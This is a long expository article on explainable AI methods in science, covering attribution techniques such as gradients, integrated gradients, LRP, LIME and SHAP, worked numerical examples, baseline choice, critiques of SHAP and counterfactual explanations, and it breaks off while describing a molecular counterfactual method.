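# Explainable AI methods and how well they work for scientists

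## What do scientists want from an explanation of a model?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model makes the predictions it does. Such models now forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins, and in some of these tasks they outperform methods built from theory. Besides accurate predictions, scientists usually want some assurance that the model is right for good reasons, and perhaps a hint of something their field does not yet know.

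In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) imagine a researcher who wants to know how students' language and mathematics skills are related. She has real records from Portuguese schools, with 32 attributes per student, including age, parents' education and grades on a scale from 0 to 20. Her model predicts a student's mathematics grade, and the attributes it uses as inputs are called *features*.

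Her simplest model uses one feature, the grade in Portuguese. The computer searches for the straight line with the smallest average squared error on the known grades and arrives at this:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Here 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese. The equation is easy to interpret. It predicts a mathematics grade of about 10.5 for a student who is average in Portuguese, and about three quarters of a point more for each additional point in Portuguese.

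She then tries a neural network with all the available features. The network multiplies the features by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants, passes the results through a simple function, and does the same twice more with new tables:

prediction = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

The x stands for a student's features, each W for a table of weights, each b for a set of constants and each σ for the simple function. Training means comparing the predictions with the known grades, nudging every weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this many times. On students whom the researcher held back for testing, the mean squared error drops from 16.0 with the straight line to 8.9 with the network, which is roughly the difference between missing by four points and missing by three. (Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra features and not from the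 network as such.)

The drawback is that nothing in the network corresponds to the 0.77. A large weight in the first table may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. She can inspect every number, but doing so doesn't help her understand the prediction. Researchers call this a *black-box model* because the path from input to output is too complex for a person to follow.

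Her network is tiny, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trains its AI forecasting system in the same step-by-step way on weather data going back to 1979, as its *Unlocking the black box* describes. This makes it hard for earth scientists to judge such a model on physical grounds, according to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). The quality of its predictions may be all they have to go on.

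### Kinds of explanation, and a muddle of words

There are two ways around the problem. A scientist can use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough to read directly, like the straight line above or a small decision tree. Or she can keep the black box and compute a *post-hoc explanation* by applying a separate method to the finished model. These methods most often produce a list of *attributions*, numbers for each feature's share in a prediction. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build many modern systems in that form. For those systems, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

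An explanation is *local* if it covers one prediction (why does the network expect a 7 for this student?) and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour over many inputs (which features matter most across all students?). Local and global explanations can differ a lot, because a feature that hardly matters on average may determine the prediction in a few unusual cases.

In practice, the distinction that causes the most trouble is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately describes what the model does, and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. Suppose a method attributes a network's prediction of a low grade to the student's many absences. A teacher would find this plausible, but it is wrong if the network based its prediction on the parents' education. An explanation can also look absurd and be faithful, which is the more interesting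 case for a scientist. The model may be bad, or it may be good and work in an unexpected way.

People who use these methods do not always distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods, though not scientists in particular. When asked how they evaluated their explanations, 44.1% said they compared them with expert knowledge, which checks plausibility, and 23.5% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Testing faithfulness requires other methods, which have their own problems.

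Researchers use the field's key terms inconsistently. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) observes that researchers generally use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish the two, reserving "explainable AI" for post-hoc methods, while Freiesleben and colleagues call much the same methods "interpretable machine learning". In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2024), Gianmarco Mengaldo, an engineer at the National University of Singapore, uses "interpretability" for what a method shows about the model and "explanation" for what a human expert then makes of it. Researchers also disagree on what counts as an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% formally defined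 what they were trying to achieve.

From here on, "interpretable" describes only models that a person can read directly. "Explanation" means the output of a method, and "explainable AI" means the whole field, including both post-hoc methods and interpretable models.

### Three things an explanation can be about

Say a method reports that the Portuguese grade is important for the mathematics grade. This could be a claim about the model, that the network's output depends on that input. It could be a claim about the data, that among these students, those with good Portuguese grades tend to have good mathematics grades. Or it could be a claim about the phenomenon, that better language skills help students learn mathematics, so extra Portuguese lessons would raise their mathematics grades.

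Each of these can be true while the others are false. The association can be in the data even if the network doesn't use the Portuguese grade, because the network can get the same information from other features. It can also exist when learning one subject doesn't help with the other, for instance because diligent students do well in both.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, illustrates the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. In one experiment, they trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to score when they computed attributions in two ways. The first method breaks the links between features, so that a feature gets credit only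 if the model uses it, and body mass index scored zero. The second takes into account what each feature's value implies about the others, and body mass index got some of the credit because it is correlated with features that the model uses.

Both scores are correct, zero as a description of the model and the positive share as a fair description of the data. Neither measures the effect of losing weight. A model can also differ greatly from the phenomenon it represents. In the same experiment, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death, which is an accurate account of what the model computes but not something a physician would take as medical advice.

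The best calculation to use depends on the purpose of the explanation, and Chen and colleagues tested this on two cases. In the case of loan applicants, the bank's model needs explaining because it decides who gets a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by importance using each calculation, then set the features to their average values one after another in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking that was true to the model.

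The other case, from cancer biology, combined real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model was trained to predict that response. This time the calculation that was true to the data did better, recovering more of the 40 genes at each position down the ranked list. A biologist choosing genes for the next round of experiments would rather have credit spread over all the genes that carry information than miss some because one model didn't use them.

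Even so, an explanation can credit a gene merely because it rises and falls together with one that matters. Scientists still need the experiment to tell the two apart. Freiesleben and colleagues make the general point that, without additional assumptions, analysing a model of this kind reveals only associations, however faithful the analysis.

### What scientists use explanations for

Scientists say they want explanations so that they can check a model, confirm that it agrees with known theory, find new hypotheses, and persuade other people to use the model.

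Scientists can use an explanation to check a model for faults, since it may expose a spurious correlation in the training data or a reaction to irrelevant details of a satellite image. They can also use it to test whether the features with the largest attributions are the ones theory would pick, such as rainfall in a model that predicts drought. Persuading others to trust the model matters most where a forecast leads to action. Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at ECMWF, argues that forecasts serve to save lives and property, so the people who receive them need grounds for trusting a model that has never explicitly learned any physics.

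In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents chose understanding patterns in data as a goal, 58.8% chose increasing trust, 52.9% chose debugging, and only 8.8% chose complying with regulations. Respondents could choose more than one goal.

Using explanations to find new hypotheses attracts the most attention but seems to be less common. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,151 articles on explainable AI in the sciences. They used a language model to filter the abstracts down to 111 candidates, then checked those by hand and found that 56 (4.9% of the total) used explanations to propose hypotheses. They call this a lower bound because the filter may have missed some. They say the true share could be as high as 49%, but that assumes about half of the articles the filter rejected also used explanations this way, and there is no obvious reason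 to believe that.

Checking a model and learning something new from it require opposite attitudes. Freiesleben and colleagues describe checking as an audit, in which a sceptical scientist compares the model with what she already knows. To make discoveries, she has to trust the model and hope to learn from it. So when an explanation contradicts the textbook, an auditor concludes that the model is faulty, while a scientist looking for discoveries concludes that the textbook might be. They can't determine who is right from the explanation alone. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend several rounds of auditing and improvement before anyone draws scientific conclusions. That seems sensible, although a scientist who corrects every disagreement with theory during the audit will leave few unexpected results to learn from.

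The best-known study of how one field uses these methods comes from the earth sciences, published by Dramsch and colleagues in *Nature Geoscience* in early 2025. People quote its figure of 6.1%, but it is unclear which papers that percentage covers. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute where several of the co-authors work, reports that the team analysed 2.3 million abstracts of "geoscience-related" articles from 2007 to 2022 on the preprint server arXiv, and that 6.1% of papers referred to XAI. That description cannot be right, because arXiv's *Annual Report 2022* gives a total of 2.2 million submissions across all subjects. The 2.3 million must therefore be roughly the whole archive, with the geoscience papers as some part of it.

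It is unclear what the 6.1% is a share of. ECMWF reports it alongside 25.5% for papers that mention AI, which suggests that both are shares of the same body of papers. If so, about one paper mentions XAI for every four that mention AI. If the 6.1% is instead a share of the AI papers, only about 1.6% of all the papers mention XAI. Neither institute's account makes clear which is correct, but either way far fewer papers mention XAI than AI.

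The team also surveyed researchers who were working on AI for natural hazards as part of a United Nations initiative. According to Fraunhofer HHI, their motives for using XAI were to build trust in AI applications, gain insights from data and make AI systems more efficient. Most also used it to analyse the processes underlying their models. Those who didn't use it cited the effort, time and resources required. According to ECMWF, explainability becomes a priority in natural hazards and surveying only when paying users or funding agencies insist on it. These respondents already belonged to an initiative for promoting AI, so enthusiasm in the wider field is probably even lower. Dramsch and colleagues therefore recommend that funders and reviewers start asking for explanations.

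### The programme of "XAI for Science"

Mengaldo wants to make explanations a regular part of the scientific method, an approach called "Explainable AI for Science". The procedure starts with a model that predicts at least as well as the best methods built on human knowledge. A post-hoc method or an interpretable design then shows *what* data weighed most in the model's results, which Mengaldo calls the "machine view". Experts, possibly with the help of a language model, compare it with the field's existing knowledge, the "human view", and try to work out *why* those data should matter. Agreement between the two views supports both the model and the theory, while disagreement is a reason for further investigation, which may lead to new knowledge.

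For this to work, the machine view has to meet three requirements. It must be accurate, which practitioners tend to assume it is, though Mengaldo says this is frequently false. It must be reproducible, at least statistically, so that repeating the same task yields the same explanation. And it must be understandable, so its features must connect with concepts that experts in the field already use. A heat map over quantities that meteorologists have no name for would not meet this last requirement, even if it were perfectly accurate.

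All three depend heavily on the assumption that the model has learned causal relationships and not just correlations. Mengaldo acknowledges this and warns that spurious patterns could lead scientists to pursue wrong answers. But the two worked examples, one on heart traces and one on extreme weather, do not show how to establish that a model has learned causal relationships. Mengaldo treats both networks as causal to illustrate the procedure, and neither example reports a discovery.

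A year later, Mengaldo restated the programme in a chapter of *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI across the sciences by Dale, Kazeev and colleagues. He now treats causality as a fourth requirement rather than a background assumption. The purposes are now to confirm existing knowledge, discover new knowledge and shape the behaviour of models, for instance by removing a bias that an explanation has exposed. Mengaldo warns that explanations can lead to false or misleading knowledge when they don't meet the requirements. He says this happens often, because scientists who apply XAI frequently don't discuss causality and assume, without checking, that their explanations are accurate and reproducible.

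## How do methods score the importance of each input?

Attribution methods can disagree even about a function that anyone can read. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁

at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, where the output is 6 + 2 = 8. Nothing about this function is hidden, but it still isn't obvious how much of the 8 belongs to each feature. The 2 comes from x₁ alone. The 6 vanishes if either feature is zero, so both have some claim to it, and the common methods differ largely in how they divide it.

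### Gradients

The simplest score is the *gradient*. It measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ + 1 = 4 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ = 2, so the scores are (4, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.04. The software that computes gradients to train a neural network also produces the scores for all features, in one forward and one backward pass. A map with ten thousand grid points needs no more passes than a table with ten columns. The model has to be smooth, though. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, and its gradient is zero between them.

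A gradient isn't yet a share of the prediction. *Input times gradient* tries to turn it into one by multiplying it by the feature's value:

score of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives (2 × 4, 3 × 2) = (8, 6). For a linear model without a constant term, such scores add up to the output. Here they add up to 14, although the output is 8, because each feature gets full credit for the shared 6.

Both scores also fail where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, which is common in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though it is the only feature and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

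Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, looks at the whole route to the input and not just its end. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, computes the gradient at many points on the way, averages these gradients and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

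score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the line in the example runs through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is 3α + 1, which averages 2.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 2.5 = 5. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 8, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference because together they account for every change in f along the line. This property is called *completeness*. In the flat example, the line crosses the slope between 0 and 1, so the feature gets its full score of 1.

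A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is not close enough to that difference.

They also tried the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours, which is chemically odd. The cause was the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

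*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides what it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the amount that unit j has to pass back, and zᵢⱼ is unit i's value times the weight of its connection to j. For example, a network with a single unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at the point (2, 1). The two contributions are 2 and −1, so the features receive 2/1 and −1/1 of the output, which gives scores of 2 and −1. When contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores become very large. A variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, and other variants favour positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules for different layers.

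LRP takes as little computation as a gradient, but it works only on neural networks and needs a rule for every kind of layer. Its scores can also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP gave their inputs different scores. For the same reason, the inputs of x₁x₂ + x₁ have no LRP scores until someone chooses a network to compute it.

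### Changing the inputs and watching the output

Other methods never look inside the model, so they work on any model that a scientist can run. *Occlusion* replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

In the example, f(0, 3) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 2, so the scores are 8 − 0 = 8 and 8 − 2 = 6, which again add up to 14. They match input times gradient because f is a straight line in each feature when the other stays constant. Occlusion takes one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. For images, researchers usually cover a patch of pixels at a time.

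In genomics, the same idea is called *in silico mutagenesis*. A model might take a stretch of DNA and predict how strongly a protein binds to it. The researcher replaces each base with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and records how the prediction changes. A sequence of 1,000 bases takes 3,001 runs, including one for the original sequence. The results are easy to interpret because each replacement is a mutation that a laboratory could make.

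Occlusion double-counts features that only have an effect together, and it can miss features that can replace each other. Suppose the sequence contains two copies of a binding site, and one is enough to produce the same output. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both score zero. The same happens with the function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1).

*Permutation importance* is the global relative of occlusion. It shuffles one feature's values among all the examples in a dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

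score of feature i = average error with feature i shuffled − average error with the real data

For the network that predicts mathematics grades, permutation importance means giving every student a random classmate's Portuguese grade. The method requires one pass through the data for each feature and each shuffle, and known answers to compare the predictions with. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and f predicts the target perfectly, shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and shuffling x₂ raises it to 2. These values match the gradient scores only by coincidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2026), a review of methods for drug design, notes that permutation importance gives no information about individual predictions and is vulnerable to correlations between features. For example,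 shuffling creates students with a top grade in one subject and failing grades in all the others, and the training data may contain no such students.

*LIME*, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the black box near one input with a model simple enough to read. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on all of them, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model g to the results:

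minimise Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The coefficients of g are the scores, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero when there are many features.

With two features that are either present or set to zero, the example has only four copies, with outputs f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 2, f(0, 3) = 0 and f(2, 3) = 8. No linear model fits all four. If the weight halves with every feature removed, and there is no penalty, the best fit gives scores of (6, 4). If all four copies count equally, the scores are (5, 3). The user has to decide what counts as "near", and the data don't determine the right choice. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the copies may all lie in a flat region, where LIME misses the feature just as a gradient does.

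### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When this is applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. If the features are revealed one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the output when it appears. A feature's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders.

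The example has two orders. If x₁ comes first, the output goes from 0 to f(2, 0) = 2 and then to 8, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 6. If x₂ comes first, the output stays at f(0, 3) = 0 and then jumps to 8, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 8. The averages are (5, 3), the same as for integrated gradients. In general, for d features,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

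Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the result gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the argument to explanations and introduced SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"). They proved that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, give zero to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

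These proofs are less decisive than they sound, because a different list of reasonable properties leads to a different method. For min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the point. Shapley values give (½, ½) because the output stays at zero unless both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients is unique, but other researchers found counterexamples to the claim as stated. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of properties, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

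Shapley values are hard to compute directly because d features form 2ᵈ sets, or about 4.3 billion for the 32 attributes in the student records. Each method in the SHAP family reduces this computation in a different way.

*KernelSHAP* works on any model. As *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review for fluid dynamics, explains, it is LIME with particular choices for the fit, the weights and the penalty. There is no penalty, and a set of s features gets the weight

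(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The formula becomes infinite when no feature or every feature is present, which forces the linear model to match the black box exactly in both cases. Under that constraint, the LIME fit to the example gives (5, 3). With all 2ᵈ sets, the result is always the exact Shapley value. In practice KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and returns an estimate. It typically fills in the missing features from a number of reference examples, so 2,000 sets and 100 reference students already require 200,000 runs of the model.

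*TreeSHAP* computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for models that combine many trees. It sends all the sets of features down each tree together and tracks what proportion reaches each leaf. The work grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth, which is roughly a million steps for 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the only earlier method for explaining single predictions of tree models could lower a feature's score when the model was changed to rely on that feature more.

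*DeepSHAP* is for neural networks. For every unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline, and multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers. This is fast but only approximate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey by Sarpong and Commey, describes the method as exact for networks made of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but the one-unit network above, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is a counterexample. At (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, DeepSHAP gives (2, −1), while the Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5).

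| Method | Scores for x₁x₂ + x₁ at (2, 3), baseline (0, 0) | Cost | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 2) | One forward and one backward pass | Differentiable |
| Input times gradient | (8, 6) | One forward and one backward pass | Differentiable |
| Integrated gradients | (5, 3) | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Differentiable |
| LRP | Depends on the network | One forward and one backward pass | Neural networks |
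| Occlusion | (8, 6) | One run per feature, plus one | Any |
| Permutation importance | None for a single point | One pass through the data per feature and shuffle | Any, with known answers |
| LIME | (6, 4) or (5, 3), depending on the weights | One run per altered copy | Any |
| Exact Shapley values | (5, 3) | 2ᵈ sets of features | Any, with few features |
| KernelSHAP | (5, 3) | Sampled sets times reference examples | Any |
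| TreeSHAP | Needs a tree | Trees × leaves × depth² | Tree models |
| DeepSHAP | Depends on the network | About one forward and one backward pass per baseline | Neural networks |

### Every baseline answers a different question

Changing the baseline can change the scores even when the model and the input stay the same. All the scores of (5, 3) assume a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 1), the model's output at the baseline is 2, so the scores must add up to the remaining 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (3, 3), which makes the two features equally important. With a baseline of (1, 0), both methods give (2.5, 4.5), which makes x₂ more important.

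Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters in climate science. They used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100, produced by one climate model with slightly different weather in each. They trained a small neural network to take a map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation and predict the global mean temperature averaged over all 80. To do this well, the network had to recognise warming caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases and ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. On simulations it had not seen, it was off by about 0.07°C on average.

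The researchers then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022, using four baselines. The usual baseline is a map of zeros, for which the network predicts about 0°C. The attributions therefore explain why the Earth is at 15.4°C rather than 0°C. They fall mostly between 55°S and 55°N, where the planet stores most of its heat from the Sun. This is correct, but most climate scientists would already know it.

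The network predicts 14.1°C from the average map for 1850–1880. With that map as the baseline, the attributions account for 1.3°C of warming. Now the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stand out. The polar regions contribute very little, although they warmed a lot. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming.

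With 2025 as the baseline (15.7°C), the attributions explain why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler. That year had a strong El Niño pattern in the simulation, but the attributions do not highlight it, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore it. Finally, using the 2070–2100 average (18°C) as the baseline gives negative attributions across most of the globe, because 2022 was 2.6°C cooler than that average.

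Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP produced almost identical maps for each baseline, so the differences between the maps come from the baselines. The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, since the network is small and nearly linear. Someone who compared one method's map for a zero baseline with the other's map for an 1850–1880 baseline would see a large disagreement and might wrongly blame the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues observe that geoscientists typically don't mention their baseline.

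Some scientists may be using a baseline, the reference value an input is compared with, without knowing it. Input times gradient and standard LRP both assume a baseline of zero, so a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. This is a problem when zero is informative, as with a month without rain. A zero baseline also makes the scores depend on units, because 0°C and 0 kelvin are very different temperatures.

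There is less choice of baseline for models that sort inputs into categories. The categories already define the alternatives, so Mamalakis and colleagues think one baseline is enough, provided it carries no information about any category. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image or random noise. But black can also carry information, as in an X-ray, where air appears dark.

### What it means to leave a feature out

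Shapley values require the model's output when some features are unknown, which is v(S) in the formula. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the method has to fill them in. One option is to use a fixed baseline. Another is to average the model's output over many plausible values. There are two ways to do this, and they give different answers when features are correlated.

The *marginal* (or interventional) version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. The *conditional* (or observational) version draws only values that fit the known ones. Suppose a model returns its first feature, f = x₁, and ignores x₂. Both features are standard normal variables, with an average of 0 and a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (1, 1).

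The marginal version fills in x₁ without regard to x₂, so the expected output is 0 both when neither input is known and when only x₂ is known. Once x₁ is known, the output is 1. So x₁ gets all the credit whichever input is revealed first, and the Shapley values are (1, 0).

In the conditional version, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.8. If x₂ comes first, it gets 0.8 and x₁ gets the remaining 0.2. If x₁ comes first, it gets 1 and x₂ gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, so x₂ receives 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

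The marginal version measures how the prediction would change if you altered one input and left the others alone. The conditional version measures how much knowing that input's value tells you about the prediction. Chen and colleagues compared the two in their experiments on mortality, loans and leukaemia.

Researchers have defended both marginal and conditional values. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost every purpose, arguing that using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal values depend on the model's behaviour for inputs that never occur. In the example, when x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 is three standard deviations from its expected value, but the marginal version still uses such pairs. This does no harm when f = x₁, but a neural network can produce erratic outputs for inputs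 unlike its training data, and those outputs then become part of the explanation.

Conditional values are also difficult to use with hundreds of features, because they require estimating how all the features depend on one another. KernelSHAP uses marginal values by default, and TreeSHAP offers both kinds. The choice between marginal and conditional values matters in drug discovery because, as Lamens and Bajorath point out, chemists tend to make series of similar molecules, so many chemical features occur together. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which kind they used in every paper with Shapley values.

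### When the decisive feature scores zero

Choosing between marginal and conditional values does not settle every problem with v(S). Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, proved that exact SHAP scores can rank features that have no bearing on a prediction above the one that determines it. They imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Its model is a small decision tree with three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. The tree makes these predictions:

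- honours students: 1
- other arts students from urban households: 7
- other arts students from non-urban households: 4
- everyone else: 0

In one example, a model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her honours status alone guarantees this prediction, so changing her household, her field or both would make no difference. But her SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for sciences.

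The zero comes from cancellation. Averaged over all 12 combinations of features, the prediction is about 1.42. Learning that she is an honours student always brings the expected prediction to 1, but the size and direction of that step depend on what was known before:

| Already known | Expected prediction before | Change on learning honours status | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
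| Urban household | 1.67 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.50 | +0.50 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.50 | +0.50 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to zero. If the tree predicted 3 and 2 for the non-honours arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours status would have the highest score, even though the predictions for honours students would be unchanged. Every combination of features is equally likely here, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional values are the same.

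Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. By this definition, only honours status is relevant for the student. They checked every possible function of four yes-or-no features for several ways that scores can mislead. The most common one occurred in more than 99% of the functions. The complete reversal in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a nonzero score, occurred in none of them, so it may be uncommon.

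*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) later extended the result by proving that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva describe similar failures in models whose output varies continuously, so the jumps in a decision tree's output cannot be the explanation.

The mathematics is right, but whether the scores are "misleading" depends on what they are supposed to mean. SHAP explains why the prediction is 1 rather than the average of 1.42. Studying sciences matters to that difference because science students have a lower average prediction than arts students. Relevance is instead about which features guarantee this prediction. Many people read a SHAP score of zero as "this feature doesn't matter", which is wrong for this student.

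An earlier version of the critique, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), did not get into NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that had published the original SHAP paper. Some users of SHAP acknowledge its limitations but defend it by its record. Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, for example, pointed in 2025 to its contributions to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote them and reply that popularity does not establish rigour. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Other researchers suggest having experts check the scores, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models.

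The same group has also proposed a repair. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of v(S), so the repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the expected prediction with a test:

v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For the student, v(S) is 1 whenever S includes honours status, so the corrected scores are (1, 0, 0). With this correction, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the problems.

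The repair has drawbacks. The corrected scores can't be negative, so they no longer show which features counted against a prediction. When the output is a continuous number such as a temperature, the user has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Checking whether some features guarantee a prediction is also too slow for complex models, so the group's tool, nuSHAP, only checks this on a sample of inputs.

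Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two. This conclusion fits the images of handwritten digits, where the average agreement was 0, but not a well-known dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84. One would also expect low agreement between two scores that measure different things, so this comparison can't show which of them a scientist should use.

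## What kinds of explanation go beyond importance scores?

Even correct importance scores may not tell a chemist what to change to make a molecule work, as Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022) point out in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*. Other methods return an altered input, a rule, a concept or a formula instead of scores.

### The smallest change that flips a prediction

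A *counterfactual* is the input closest to the original for which the model makes a different prediction:

minimise d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and d is a measure of the distance between them. When the output is a number, the user decides how much it has to change. In the straight-line model of school grades, a student with an 11 in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics grade of 9.3. If the pass mark is 10, the counterfactual is the same student with a 12 in Portuguese, for whom the model predicts 10.04.

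Molecules are harder because their atoms and bonds are either there or not, so there is no simple gradient to follow. MMACE, the method of Wellawatte and colleagues, relies on trial and error. It writes the molecule as a line of text in a notation called SELFIES, then deletes, inserts or replaces up to two symbols at random, and does this until it has 3,000 variants. The black box makes a prediction for each one. MMACE discards the variants with an unchanged prediction, groups the rest by structure, and returns the variant in each group that is most similar to the original. It measures similarity by comparing small groups of neighbouring atoms:

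similarity = groups found in both molecules / groups found in at least one of them

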